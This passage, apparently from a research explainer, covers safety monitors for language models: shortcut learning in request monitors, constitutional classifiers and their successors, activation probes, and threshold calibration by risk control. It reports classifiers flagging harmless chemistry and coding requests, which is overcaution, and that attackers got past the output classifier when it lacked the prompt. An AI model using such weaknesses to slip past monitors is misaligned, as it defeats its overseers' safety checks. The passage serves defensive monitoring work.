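| The same, with harmless requests also in three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with more harmless requests containing alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only harmful requests had indirect wording, the monitor learned to treat indirect wording as suspicious. Adding matched harmless requests corrected most of this error but lowered detection by 9 percentage points. Adding unmatched ones could make the monitor worse. In another test, Karne added 1,350 harmless requests that merely resembled harmful ones to the training set with original wording, and detection on answered requests fell to 4%. So a monitor uses a writing style as a shortcut when that style appears under only one label. Training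 on refusals alone is an extreme case, because the monitor sees only one style and one label.

All seven monitors read only requests, so their detection rates don't apply to output monitors, which read replies. An output monitor might do considerably better, because a mildly worded request can still produce a plainly dangerous answer. For 344 requests, the model refused the bluntest version and answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

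The argument about value carries over, since only an answer can do harm. Suppose a team can label 1,000 outputs from the invented traffic. It would find no harmful answers if it labelled refusals, and about one if it labelled random non-refusals. If it labelled outputs that the earlier monitor flagged with 8% precision, it would find about 83, but the monitor already catches all of those. The team should probably label some answers that the monitor passed, concentrating on sensitive subjects, and also label harmless answers on the same subjects in the same style.

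### Monitors trained on both classes

Constitutional classifiers follow this approach. Anthropic generated harmful and harmless examples from a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. According to Anthropic, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and increased compute by 23.7%.

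Attackers found ways around it, partly because the output classifier didn't receive the prompt. The 2026 successors therefore evaluate each output in the context of the conversation that led to it. The next table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
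|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading prompt and output together | 0.038% | 150 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 28 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.005 |

The final system refused 0.05% of all queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The table suggests a smaller drop of about a third, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the team measured it again. The gains in cost and resistance to attack look more solid. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false alarm rate can hardly be higher.

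The probe in the last row is a weighted sum of the main model's activations at every layer, converted into a probability of harm. It scores every token, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin identically, ordinary training would push the probe toward a middling score on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight in training to the places where the score is highest. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the harm starts. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the final score combines the two with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

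*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared monitors on full responses from one open model. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982. Two monitors that read the text reached 0.995 and 0.996 but used more compute.

A classifier can have a low false alarm rate on average but a high one on particular subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. If 1% of the harmless answers in the invented traffic concerned chemistry at that level, those answers alone would produce about 250 false alarms at the higher rate. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests that the smaller ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough.

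Stricter detection can also flag more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that this happened during routine coding and debugging when the company introduced a newer classifier.

### Setting the threshold with labelled outputs

Even a good monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that gives the text a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ, so a higher λ means more alarms. They choose λ by risk control, a statistical method that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit.

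To limit false alarms, the team runs the monitor on n labelled safe outputs and counts how many it flags at each λ. If it flags k of them, the method allows that λ only when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. It then picks the largest allowed λ, which catches the most harm. The added 1 compensates for the chance that the sample looks better than future traffic. For a limit of 0.1%, the team needs at least 999 safe outputs with no false alarms, or 9,999 with at most nine.

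That guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds with a chosen probability. At a probability of 95%, this version would require about 3,000 safe outputs with no false alarms.

These outputs must come from the same distribution as the traffic. If they are all refusals, the guarantee covers only refusals, and the monitor could flag every recipe without violating it. But a team that knows harm is rare hardly needs labels for this step, because it can limit false alarms by capping the share of traffic the monitor flags.

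Limiting missed harm requires labelled harmful answers. The formula is the same, except that k now counts the harmful answers the monitor passes, and the method picks the smallest allowed λ. For a limit of 10%, nine harmful answers are enough if the monitor catches them all, and the version with 95% confidence needs 29. However, the threshold that catches all nine might also flag half the traffic. If the smallest λ that meets the limit on misses is higher than the largest λ that meets the limit on false alarms, no threshold meets both, and the team needs a better monitor.

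The experiments show how much the method depends on the underlying score. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, the method caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset, using scores from a model trained for that dataset. It caught 32% in another, using scores from Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier. Both tests set a false alarm limit of 20%, which would permit nearly 20,000 false alarms in the invented traffic, so neither result shows how the method performs at the lower rates a service needs.

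Calibration can also go wrong when new text differs from the calibration sample. Guan and colleagues set six monitors to flag 1% of safe calibration responses. On test responses, the false alarm rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%, and all four probes flagged more than 2%. A team that calibrates once should therefore keep checking what share of traffic its monitor flags, which requires no labels, and label new harmful answers when attacks change.
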